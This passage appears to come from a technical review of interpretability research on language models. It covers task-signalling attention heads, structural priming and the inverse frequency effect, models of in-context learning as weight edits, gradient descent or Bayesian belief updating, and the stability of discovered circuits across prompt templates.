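Yang and colleagues selected heads by their outputs. They used the logit lens, which multiplies a single head's output $o_h$ by the model's final matrix $W_U$. The result, $W_U o_h$, shows which words that output would promote directly.

Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives its highest scores to words such as "cities" and "towns" when the prompt is "The capital city of Japan is". It does the same for "England London, Korea Seoul, Japan", which contains no such word. When the prompt is about which company makes a product, the head promotes "companies".

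Yang and colleagues call a head of this kind a lexical task head. A head qualifies if at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on a prepared list of words describing the task, for at least 10 per cent of the prompts in one style. They identified these heads separately for instructions and examples, using prompts that the model answered correctly. On average over 17 tasks, 73 per cent of the heads were common to both styles. Unrelated tasks often involved different heads, so the overlap is not just due to heads that qualify for every task.

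The criterion is lenient, and the choice of words is partly subjective, although lists written by three other language models yielded similar heads. Instructions also often contain a word from the list, which a head could copy, but copying can't explain why the same heads promote those words after a series of examples.

To test whether the heads affect the answer, the team gave the model only "Japan:" as a prompt. They replaced each lexical task head's output with $\alpha \bar a_h$, where $\bar a_h$ is the head's average output on informative prompts and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Averages from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from prompts about currencies did not, even though the two tasks share some of these heads. The heads therefore carry a similar task signal whether the prompt uses instructions or examples.

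The patches recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task. On two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country a park is in, they recovered 12 to 50 per cent. The experiments do not show whether a model needs these heads when a prompt already works.

### Signal strength and failed prompts

Prompts that ask for the same thing can give very different results. On antonyms, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied by a factor of four between prompts. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this variation to how strongly the lexical task heads respond. (Different wordings of an instruction may also change the circuit itself.)

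They found that successful prompts activated more of these heads than failed ones, and that the heads' output vectors were longer. Adding examples had the same effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy and the heads' output strength rose together as the number of examples increased. In experiments with patterns of repeated words, Wessel likewise found that extra examples mainly strengthened heads that were already involved.

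Accuracy and head strength might rise together because both depend on something else, so the team intervened on prompts that had failed. They replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with scaled averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the failures, and within limits a larger scale corrected more. The remaining failures must have another cause, or correcting them must require a signal that these heads don't carry.

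Strengthening the lexical task heads also affected a later step, in which other heads retrieve the answer. Yang and colleagues use the term "retrieval heads" for heads whose outputs decode to the answer, such as "Tokyo". These heads supply facts the model learned in training, unlike the retrieval heads that find a passage in a long prompt. After the intervention, more of the fact-retrieving heads promoted the correct answer, and each contributed more to that answer's score. Without a strong task signal, the model may produce a loosely related word instead. When asked who made the Bluesmobile, a car from *The Blues Brothers*, it sometimes gave the name of the film.

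Amplifying heads too much also causes errors. On programming problems set in JavaScript, moderately amplifying the "Python" heads made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct switch to Python 90 per cent of the time. When they were amplified more strongly, the model only repeated the word "Python".

A second task can also weaken the intended one. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", "North Korea" could be either the missile's maker or its country. The model answered "America" instead of the intended maker, Dodge. On prompts with this ambiguous entry, the heads for producers were less active and the heads for countries were more active.

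Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a puzzle about lists of numbers. With the examples "[2, 5] → 2" and "[3, 4] → 4", the model chose the even number from new lists 94 per cent of the time. When they changed the second example to "[4, 3] → 4", it never did, because choosing the first number now also fitted both examples. The fall to zero shows that one change of order can determine which of two valid rules the model follows, not that the model failed to find a rule. The lexical evidence is weaker here, since the heads assigned to the "even" rule decoded to words such as "pair" and "duo".

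### Why the two results can both hold

The 73 per cent and the 4 heads out of 20 refer to different sets of heads. Davidson and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues selected heads that promote words for the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found little overlap between the lexical task heads and the top 20 function-vector heads. A model can therefore use different function-vector heads for instructions and examples while using many of the same lexical task heads for both.

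The two measures also treat strength differently. If a head ranks 15th for examples and 25th for instructions, comparing top-20 lists counts it as belonging only to examples. Under Yang and colleagues' threshold, the same head could count for both styles, and the difference would appear as a difference in strength.

The rule used to select heads can produce such a contrast on its own, as Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) showed in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They gave four models examples of the same relations in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions. They then ranked heads by causal effect, as for function vectors, and separately by how consistently a head's outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. Between 0 and 4 heads were in the top 20 of both rankings.

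The sums of these heads' outputs also had different effects. In one test, a prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of French translation and ended with "salty". A function vector from English antonym examples raised the probability of "sweet" in Llama-3.1-70B by 56 percentage points. One from French examples promoted the beginnings of French words instead, and one from multiple-choice questions promoted an opening bracket. The vector from the consistent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases, but it had little effect when the prompt contained no trace of the task.

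Opiełka and colleagues used the same function-vector heads for every format, so the difference between formats came from those heads' outputs. Two prompts can therefore use the same head but produce different outputs from it. The experiment did not include instructions, and nobody has tested whether the consistent heads are also lexical task heads.

### What a joint test would measure

A joint test would apply both selection rules to the same model, using the same questions after an instruction and after examples. The two sets of prompts should be matched for accuracy, since lexical task heads respond more strongly when the model answers correctly. The test would record every head's causal effect and the length and direction of its output under both kinds of prompt. Comparing effects across all heads would avoid the arbitrary cut-off at 20.

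The test also needs a measure of how repeatable each selection is. If two separate samples of example prompts produced top-20 lists with 16 heads in common, an overlap of 4 with the instruction list would indicate a real difference. If the two samples shared only 6 heads, an overlap of 4 could simply reflect unstable selection. Selections can vary even on the same tasks. When Nam and colleagues fitted gates to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ten times on the same grammar tasks, 73 per cent of heads supported performance in at least one fit, but only 0.7 per cent did so in all ten.

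Experimenters should also remove and restore heads in groups, because testing one component at a time can underestimate the effect of components that work together. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that copying an instruction's summary at two layers together helped more than the sum of the separate effects. In one task, layers 3 and 7 were among the most effective pairs, but each layer did much less on its own.

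The most informative experiment would remove the function-vector heads for one prompt style, either instructions or examples, and measure how the lexical task heads respond. If the lexical task heads' signal weakens in that style alone, separate heads for instructions and examples feed a common representation of the task. If the signal stays the same while accuracy falls, the function-vector heads affect the answer by another route. Removing the lexical task heads while the model runs prompts that already work would then show how much each style depends on them.

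## What does priming show about how a model updates on what it has read?

Earlier text can influence what follows even when it contains no instruction and no example of a task. English speakers can say "gave her a book" (the double-object form) or "gave a book to her" (the prepositional form), which mean much the same. After hearing or reading one form, people are more likely to use it in their next sentence, even with different words. Psychologists call this structural priming. The first sentence is the prime and the second is the target. Because both forms are acceptable, researchers can measure how much a prime shifts the preference between them and what makes the shift larger.

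### Priming in language models

For *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021), Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues built a corpus of about 1.3 million prime–target pairs. In a typical pair, the prime is either "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" or "A pilot bought an attorney a pie", and the target is "The professor sent the tea to the band". In the core set, prime and target have no words in common, not even "the" or "to", so a model can't do better by repeating a word. The nouns and verbs are also unrelated in meaning.

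The measure compares the probability of the same target after the two primes. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two forms, $T$ is the target and $P$ inside the brackets is the prime, the priming effect is

$$\mathrm{PE}(X) = \log P(T_X \mid P_X) - \log P(T_X \mid P_Y).$$

If the matching prime makes the target twice as probable as the other prime does, the effect is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

In GPT-2 large, the matching prime made the target more probable for 65 per cent of prepositional targets and 72 per cent of double-object ones. Sinclair and colleagues tested 11 models from the GPT-2, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo families, and also tested active and passive sentences. Only the two largest GPT-2 models showed a positive average effect for all four kinds of sentence. In some of the others, a prime of one form made both forms of the target more likely, which is a general bias rather than priming.

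Several changes to the texts altered the size of the effect in GPT-2 large:

- Repeating a word from the prime in the target increased it. A shared verb helped more than shared nouns, and for double-object sentences shared function words such as "the" helped most. In people, function words have little influence of this kind.
- Short sentences such as "you might come" between prime and target reduced it, and the drop was drastic for sentences about giving.
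- Adding more primes of the same form, up to five, increased it steadily. The comparison was always with a single prime of the other form, so part of the increase may come simply from having more text in the same style.
- Nonsensical primes, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", weakened it for double-object targets and made it negative for prepositional ones. The model's response to structure is therefore not independent of meaning.

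*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) shows where in a sentence priming appears. The targets "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" both begin with "The girl gave the", so over those words, whatever a prime adds to one form's score it subtracts from the other's. This partly explains why only 26 to 38 per cent of items showed priming in both directions in GPT-2 large and several 7-billion-parameter models. Priming was clearest at the word after the second noun ("to" or "the"), where the grammar of the two forms differs.

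Jumelet and colleagues also found that shared verbs, prepositions and determiners predicted the strength of priming better than anything else they measured. So when prime and target share words, some of the apparent structural priming may be the copying of individual words, a possibility that the core pairs rule out.

### The inverse frequency effect

People show stronger priming when the prime is surprising, a pattern called the inverse frequency effect. English speakers use "give" more often in the double-object form ("gave her a book") than in the prepositional form ("gave a book to her"), so the prepositional form is less expected. Both forms make speakers more likely to use the same form later, but the prepositional form has the larger effect.

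In a regression on 30,000 items, Jumelet and colleagues found that models, too, show stronger priming when they gave the prime a low probability and when the prime's verb usually takes the other form. The regression explained about a quarter of the variation in priming. But the priming effect compares two primes, so a high value can mean that the surprising prime had a strong influence or that the expected one did.

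*Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) uses the inverse frequency effect to choose between two explanations of priming from psychology. One is residual activation, in which a structure stays active for a while after use and so is easier to use again. The other is error-driven learning, in which people predict what they will hear and adjust their expectations more when the prediction is further off. Only error-driven learning explains why a surprising prime would have a larger effect.

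A simple rule makes the difference concrete. Let $b$ be the probability that a verb takes the prepositional form, according to the model. If the shift is proportional to the error, with a constant $\eta$, then

- a prepositional prime raises the preference for prepositional targets by $\eta(1-b)$
- a double-object prime lowers it by $\eta b$.

With $\eta = 0.2$ and a verb like "give" with $b = 0.2$, the surprising prepositional prime shifts the preference by 0.16 and the expected double-object prime by only 0.04. Plotting the signed shift against $b$ gives a line with slope $-\eta$ for both kinds of prime. Under pure residual activation, both lines are flat.

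Zhou and colleagues plotted these lines for 22 verbs. As a check, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a single prime sentence, using an error-driven method that changes its weights. Both lines sloped downwards, but only the slope for double-object primes was clearly below zero. They then put the prime in the context without changing the weights. The table gives the slopes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, for sentences in which the recipient is a pronoun such as "her".

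| Model | After a prepositional prime | After a double-object prime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 (−0.043 to 0.065) | −0.037 (−0.090 to 0.015) |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.020 (−0.067 to 0.026) | −0.086 (−0.126 to −0.045) |
| Llama-2-13B | −0.059 (−0.113 to −0.005) | −0.099 (−0.134 to −0.063) |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.078 (−0.121 to −0.035) | −0.078 (−0.114 to −0.043) |

None of the three sizes of GPT-2 showed the effect in context. Without pronouns, the slopes in the larger models were still negative, but every interval included zero. Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models implicitly compute an error signal as they read the prime. The larger models also come from different families and had more training data, so size may not be the cause. Jumelet and colleagues pooled GPT-2 large with larger models in their regression, so their result is consistent with GPT-2 large showing no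 effect.

The same figures suggest that error explains only part of the priming. If the shift depended on error alone, the vertical gap between the two lines at $b = 0$ would equal $\eta$. In GPT-3 the gap is 0.18, but the slopes imply that $\eta$ is only about 0.08. By this rough estimate, a little over two-fifths of the gap depends on surprise, and the fraction is almost the same in Llama-2-13B. The rest of the gap is the same for every verb, as we would expect from residual activation. Some psychologists think that both mechanisms operate in people too.

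A model could also repeat unusual structures more often because it learned to do so from human writing, without computing any error. Jumelet and colleagues point out that if people adapt more after a surprising sentence, their writing will contain that pattern, and a model can learn it. To test this, they suggest training models on text with controlled statistics and checking whether the effect appears when the training text does not contain it.

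### Adding a vector from a primed run

Another approach is to examine what a prime leaves in the model's activations. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, extracted vectors from primed runs in much the same way as researchers extract task vectors from examples:

1. Give the model several sentences with the same verb in the same form, for instance "give" in the prepositional form.
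2. Record the residual stream at the verb of the last sentence. That sentence has not yet revealed its form, so any information about the form must come from the earlier ones.
3. Average the recorded vectors over ten such texts. Do this for each verb, form and layer.
4. Take a target sentence with a different verb and no prime, add the vector at its verb in the same layer, and measure the preference between the two forms.

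They tested six of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B, and found no qualitative difference in two smaller Llama 3 models. At layer 10, vectors from both kinds of prime often moved the preference in the same direction. From layer 15 on, the vectors reproduced priming for all 22 target verbs. Vectors from prepositional primes raised the preference for the prepositional form, and vectors from double-object primes lowered it. A single vector at a single position can therefore produce the basic effect of the prime.

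#### Editing the verb's bias

The next experiment tested whether the model uses the information about verb bias in these vectors. Verb bias is a matter of degree, so Zhou and colleagues needed a way to set it to a chosen value, not just to switch it on or off. They described each vector by its position $z$ along the 50 directions in which the vectors varied most, and fitted a regression that predicts a bias score, $\hat y = \beta_0 + \beta \cdot z$. The smallest change that moves the score to a new value $y^*$ is

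$$\Delta z = \frac{y^* - \hat y}{\lVert \beta \rVert^2}\,\beta.$$

For example, if $\beta = (3, 4)$ and the score should rise by 5, then $\Delta z = \tfrac{5}{25}(3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8)$. The score then rises by $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$.

With unedited vectors, the preference for the prepositional form was stronger when the prime's verb had a stronger prepositional bias. When the researchers changed each bias from $b$ to $1-b$, this relationship reversed. When they gave every verb the same extreme bias, either 0 or 1, it disappeared. The edits worked from layer 5, well before the vectors produced reliable priming. This is causal evidence that the verb bias in the vector affects later layers.

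But the unedited vectors showed the opposite of the inverse frequency effect. A prepositional prime is less surprising when its verb usually takes that form, so it should have a smaller effect, yet its vector shifted the preference further.

#### An error signal without error-driven behaviour

Zhou and colleagues then looked for the error itself. They defined it as $e = b - s$, where $s$ is 1 for a prepositional prime and 0 for a double-object one. For "give" with $b = 0.2$, the error is −0.8 after a prepositional prime and 0.2 after a double-object prime. Correcting a negative error means shifting towards the prepositional form, and correcting a positive one means shifting towards the double-object form.

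A regression could predict this quantity from the vectors, even for verbs it was not fitted on. The rank correlation between predicted and true values reached 0.91 in the middle layers. Editing the error had no effect at layer 10, but from layer 15 it shifted the preference as error-driven updating predicts. The unedited vectors still did not produce the inverse frequency effect. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode an error signal that the model does not use when they are simply added.

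The evidence that the model computes an error is weaker than the correlation suggests. Because $e$ is $b$ minus $s$, any linear method that can read the verb's bias and the prime's form can also read their difference, whether or not the model computes it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the prime's form dominates part of the signal, so editing the error also partly edits the form. Layer 15 is also where vectors carrying the form begin to produce priming.

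The inverse frequency effect may also be missing because of how Zhou and colleagues extracted the vectors. Each vector is the whole residual stream at the verb, rather than the difference between a primed and an unprimed run, so it includes the prime verb's own bias. Adding it to another verb could hide an effect in the opposite direction. Subtracting the vector for the same verb without a prime would remove much of this bias. In an ordinary run, words after the verb can also attend directly to the prime, and adding the vector does not reproduce this. Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own extraction method and suggest recording vectors at later positions.

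### Context as a change in weights

A surprising prime may change the computation in a way that no single added vector can reproduce. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the part a vector can't reproduce may resemble a change in weights. They cite a proof by Dherin and colleagues that a context has the same effect on a transformer block as a small edit to its MLP weights.

The formula for that edit follows from one requirement. If $a$ is the MLP's input without the context and $a + \delta$ its input with it, we must add to the first weight matrix $W$ a matrix $M$ such that

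$$(W + M)a = W(a + \delta), \quad\text{so}\quad Ma = W\delta.$$

Try a matrix of the form $M = u a^{\top}$, where $u$ is a vector still to be found. Then $Ma = u(a^{\top}a) = u\lVert a \rVert^2$. For this to equal $W\delta$, we need $u = W\delta / \lVert a \rVert^2$, which gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

Every column of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of the same vector, $W\delta$, so the matrix has rank one. The derivation works whenever $a$ is not zero.

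Now let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, with $a = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (0, 1)$. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W + \Delta W)a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

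The result is $a + \delta$, as required. The edited matrix still leaves the vector (0, 1) unchanged, because that vector is perpendicular to $a$. Any numbers in the second column of $\Delta W$ would also give $a + \delta$, since the second entry of $a$ is zero. Dherin and colleagues proved that the formula gives the smallest such edit, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

In a model with a residual stream, the attention output also bypasses the MLP, so one must add the vector $\delta$ at the end as well to match the block's full output. Dherin and colleagues compare this added vector to steering vectors and function vectors.

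Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position and every layer, and confirmed it numerically in a five-layer transformer. Each position in each layer needs its own edit. For example, if the context adds (0, −1) at another position where $a$ is again (1, 0), the lower left entry of $\Delta W$ must be −1 instead of 1, so no single $\Delta W$ works at both positions. The stored matrix remains the identity at both.

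The separate edits may still have much in common. Dherin and colleagues tested this on one type of task in a very small model, a one-layer transformer that predicts the values of a linear function from examples. They fitted one fixed edit to as many as 100 questions about the same context. As the number of questions grew, the edited model without the context came close to matching the original model's answers with the context on new questions.

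Such edits exist whatever the context does, so they are equally compatible with a model that shows the inverse frequency effect and one that doesn't. To explain the effect, we would need to know why a surprising prime leads to a larger or different $\delta$, which the algebra doesn't show. Zhou and colleagues also didn't compute any weight edits for their primes, so the link they suggest remains a hypothesis.

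### Context as gradient descent

A more specific proposal is that a model learns from its context by gradient descent, the method used to adjust weights during training. Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and by more when the error is larger. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that a simplified attention layer can have the same effect in a single pass, without changing any weights.

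Suppose a prompt gives pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and asks for the value that goes with a new $x$. A simple predictor uses $\hat y = wx$. One step of gradient descent on the squared errors, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the prediction to

$$w'x = wx - \eta \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\, x_i x.$$

The sum has the form of an attention output without the softmax. The product $x_i x$ measures how well example $i$ matches the new case, and the bracket is the predictor's error on that example. With $w = 0$, $\eta = 0.1$ and the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), one step raises $w$ to $0.1(2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$, so the prediction for $x = 3$ is 3. Attention can compute the same prediction directly, as $0.1(2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3) = 3$. The right answer is 6, and further steps would bring the prediction closer to it.

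Dherin and colleagues give a set of weights that makes a layer without softmax carry out exactly this calculation. This proves that such a layer can implement gradient descent, but not that language models do. Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe an objection by Shen and colleagues (2023) that these demonstrations assume a model trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models are trained to predict ordinary text. Shen and colleagues found inconsistencies when they compared in-context learning with gradient descent in real language models.

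In a later test, Dherin and colleagues compared their implicit weight edits with real fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced the error in a similar way, and their weight changes had similar directions. But this model was also trained to predict linear functions from examples, so the objection still applies.

Describing an update as gradient descent is also not enough to make it learning. If a weight matrix changes by any amount $G$, that change is one step of gradient descent with learning rate $h$ on the artificial loss

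$$L(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G^{\top}W).$$

Dherin and colleagues make this point about their own result. The claim is informative only if the loss measures how badly the model does at the task.

The inverse frequency effect provides such a test in ordinary language models. The simple rule for priming, in which the shift is proportional to the error, is a step of gradient descent on the squared difference between expected and observed form. The larger models shift in the direction this rule predicts, but part of their priming does not depend on the error, so one gradient step does not fully describe what they do.

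### Context as evidence

In the Bayesian account, the model behaves as if it had beliefs about what kind of text it is reading and updated them as it read. Bayes' rule is simple when written in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a hypothesis is true to the probability that it is false. The log-odds after reading a text equal the log-odds before reading it plus a term for the evidence in the text.

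Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied this to personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, after up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also added steering vectors at various strengths. Their formula for the log-odds that the model answers in line with the persona is

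$$\log o = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the strength of steering. (The letters $a$ and $b$ here are new constants.) The constant $b$ stands for the model's initial belief in the persona, $a$ for the effect of steering, and $\gamma$ for the weight of each piece of evidence. The exponent reflects the fact that each further example adds less than the one before.

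The probability of a persona-consistent answer is $\sigma(\log o)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped sigmoid function. Take $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ for illustration, so that without steering the log-odds are $-4 + \sqrt{N}$:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of a persona-consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

The curve is a sigmoid in $N^{1-\alpha}$, which here is the square root of $N$, and steering shifts it left or right. If the probability reaches 50 per cent after 16 examples without steering, it does so after 9 when steering adds 1 to the log-odds and after 25 when steering subtracts 1. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's initial belief, and examples as evidence. Their effects on the log-odds add, so one can compensate for the other.

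Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to part of the data and predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average. The formula also predicted how many examples would bring the persona's probability to 50 per cent, with a correlation of 0.97. The formula worked similarly for a task with switched sentiment labels, which involves no persona.

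This is strong evidence that the formula describes the model's average behaviour within the range tested, but weaker evidence that the model performs Bayesian inference. The function that turns a model's scores into probabilities will produce an S-shaped curve for any mechanism whose effect on the score grows steadily. An ideal Bayesian reasoner who treated the examples as independent would also give each the same weight. Bigelow and colleagues added the exponent because earlier work had shown that models respond more slowly than such a reasoner would.

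Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, including Phi-4-mini. Very strong steering broke the pattern. The formula assumes that a steering vector has the same effect at every context length, which may not be true in a long conversation.

### Which account fits priming?

The inverse frequency effect is evidence against residual activation as the whole explanation in the larger models. But a Bayesian reader can also show the effect, so it does not favour gradient descent over Bayesian inference. Suppose some texts lean towards the prepositional form, which adds 1 to the log-odds of that form for every verb. In those texts, a verb that normally takes the form 20 per cent of the time would take it 40 per cent of the time, and one that normally takes it 90 per cent would take it 96 per cent. A prepositional sentence with the first verb doubles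 the odds that the text leans that way, since $0.40/0.20 = 2$, while one with the second verb raises them by only about 7 per cent. The surprising sentence is better evidence about the text, so it should change the reader's expectations more.

The formula Bigelow and colleagues fitted omits this effect because it weights every example equally. A Bayesian model of priming would need to weight each prime by how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than another.

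Priming increases with the number of primes, which fits residual activation, gradient descent and Bayesian inference. It also weakens with distance, which fits residual activation best. In the simplest versions of the other two accounts, the order of the text does not matter, because one gradient step adds up the errors on all the examples, and Bayes' rule gives the same result for independent pieces of evidence in any order. To explain the effect of distance, both accounts must also assume that older material counts for less. Attention could cause this, for instance if later text diluted the weight that heads give to the prime.

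The vector experiments are harder to interpret. Adding the vectors shifted the model's preference much as residual activation would, with no extra shift for surprising primes. Zhou and colleagues recorded the vectors at the verb, and if the model had finished updating by then, surprising primes should have shifted the vectors more. The update may therefore happen after the verb, or the verb's own bias may hide it.

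Priming in the larger models therefore suggests that the update depends partly on surprise, but it doesn't show which algorithm produces the update. To separate gradient descent from Bayesian inference, an experiment could vary the number of earlier primes while keeping the next one equally surprising. A gradient step with a fixed learning rate would produce the same shift however many primes came before. A Bayesian learner estimating how strongly the text leans towards the primed form would shift less with each prime, because it would already have more evidence.

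## Does rewording a prompt change the circuit?

Several studies have found that a model often handles different wordings of the same task in different ways, although some of the differences they report come from the search method. Researchers usually look for the circuit behind a behaviour using prompts built from a few templates, so what they describe as the model's circuit for the task may not apply to other wordings.

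The standard example is the indirect-object task. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other always works. If A stands for the answer and B for the giver, the example has the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary). Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which has the order BABA, but a person would treat the two sentences as the same problem.

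### Finding and comparing circuits

The edges of a circuit are connections such as the one from an early head's output to a later head's query. Even GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges, so patching each one on many prompts is slow. Most of the studies below instead use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation.

In the most common method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted version, such as one where a third person gives the drink. They score each edge by multiplying the change in its activation between the two versions by the average gradient along a path from one to the other. They then average each edge's scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages.

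They then check whether the circuit accounts for the model's behaviour. They let the circuit's edges respond to the original prompt and hold all other edges at their values from the corrupted one. If $m$ is the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If $m$ is 0 on the corrupted prompt, 4 in the full model and 3 with only the circuit responding, faithfulness is 0.75. It can exceed 1 if the circuit does better than the full model, or fall below 0 if it pushes towards the wrong answer.

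The usual measure of similarity between two circuits is Jaccard overlap, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two 100-edge circuits that share 20 edges have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. If they share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67, so a middling overlap can mean that the circuits share most of their edges.

### How much circuits vary when the wording does not

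A circuit search can return different edges even when the wording hasn't changed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this by bootstrapping. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit on each. On the indirect-object task, the circuits' average overlap was 0.67 in GPT-2 small and 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B.

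Some of this variation comes from the model, because an edge can matter more on one prompt than on another. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a typical edge's effect had a standard deviation of about half its mean. Gradient estimates added noise, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Circuits from paraphrased prompts overlapped more than those from bootstrap samples, by 0.89 in GPT-2 small and 0.88 in Llama-3.2-1B. The two conditions differed in more than wording, so this may not mean that rewording changes a circuit less than drawing another sample of the same prompts. The Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of prompts in the bootstrap runs and 16 per cent in the paraphrase runs. A circuit averaged over many prompts can also remain stable when individual templates use different edges, as long as the mixture of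 templates stays similar.

The choice of method also matters. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how the gradients were computed reduced the overlap on the indirect-object task to 0.07. But the two circuits were small, with six and nine edges, so 0.07 means one shared edge out of 14. Circuits this small also disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so neither was a good account of the task.

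Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrapping exceeds 0.8. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task for which they list figures meets this standard.

### Templates with almost no edges in common

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) first tries to reduce the noise. EAP-IG gives every step between the corrupted and original prompts equal weight, even if an activation barely changes during some of them. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and by 9 in the second, where the gradient is 0. Its contribution to the output is $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 9 = 1$, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 10 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets 5.

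Their alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step, which gives 1 in this example. The circuits CEAP found in separate samples of 1,000 prompts from the same template overlapped with each other at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more.

They then found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject–verb agreement, where the model must follow a phrase such as "The teachers from the schools" with a plural verb. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Noise in the search can't easily explain this result, because it would also have reduced overlap within the groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M on this task, and in both models on the indirect-object task.

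These templates differ in syntax as well as wording. After "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb agrees with the first noun. After "The teachers the parent", as in "the teachers the parent knows", it agrees with the second, so a model may need different steps to find the right noun. The result is good evidence that one label, such as "subject–verb agreement", can cover several circuits, but weaker evidence that simply paraphrasing a prompt would change its circuit.

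Differences between the circuits for two prompts can matter for interventions. The circuit for "The teachers the parent" and the circuit for the prompt about senators had an overlap of 0.13. On the teachers prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, and the prompt's own circuit gave it 0.07 more. The senators circuit gave the wrong form 0.22 more probability than the correct one. The teachers circuit worked fairly well on the senators prompt, where it favoured the correct form by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

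Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because a task can take endlessly many forms. That follows only if the model keeps using new circuits for new templates. But in GPT-2 small, 30 subject–verb templates produced only two well-separated groups, so a few circuits might cover most wordings.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to zero, would make templates share a circuit, since a model with fewer connections has less room for redundant circuits. They used existing models trained on Python code, and the task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, overlap between templates rose only from 0.31 to 0.34. Two ordinary models scored 0.37 and 0.38. On a second coding task, the sparsest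 model scored higher than the ordinary ones, with 0.45 against 0.39 and 0.42. But overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose with sparsity, so the sparse models may simply use the same parts for more purposes.

Faithfulness also varies greatly from prompt to prompt, but this variation is weak evidence about the circuit. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as $|1 - f|$, which was as high as 20 on one prompt even when they had found the circuit on that prompt alone. This is mostly because $f$ is divided by the change in the full model's preference between the two versions of a prompt, which can be very small. If the full model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's changes by 0.21, then $f = 21$ and unfaithfulness is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.2.

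### Does a circuit for one version explain another?

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested circuits from one version of a task on another, because overlap does not show whether the edges that differ are important. They made 32 versions of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. The indirect-object task, for instance, could involve three people instead of two, or letters instead of names.

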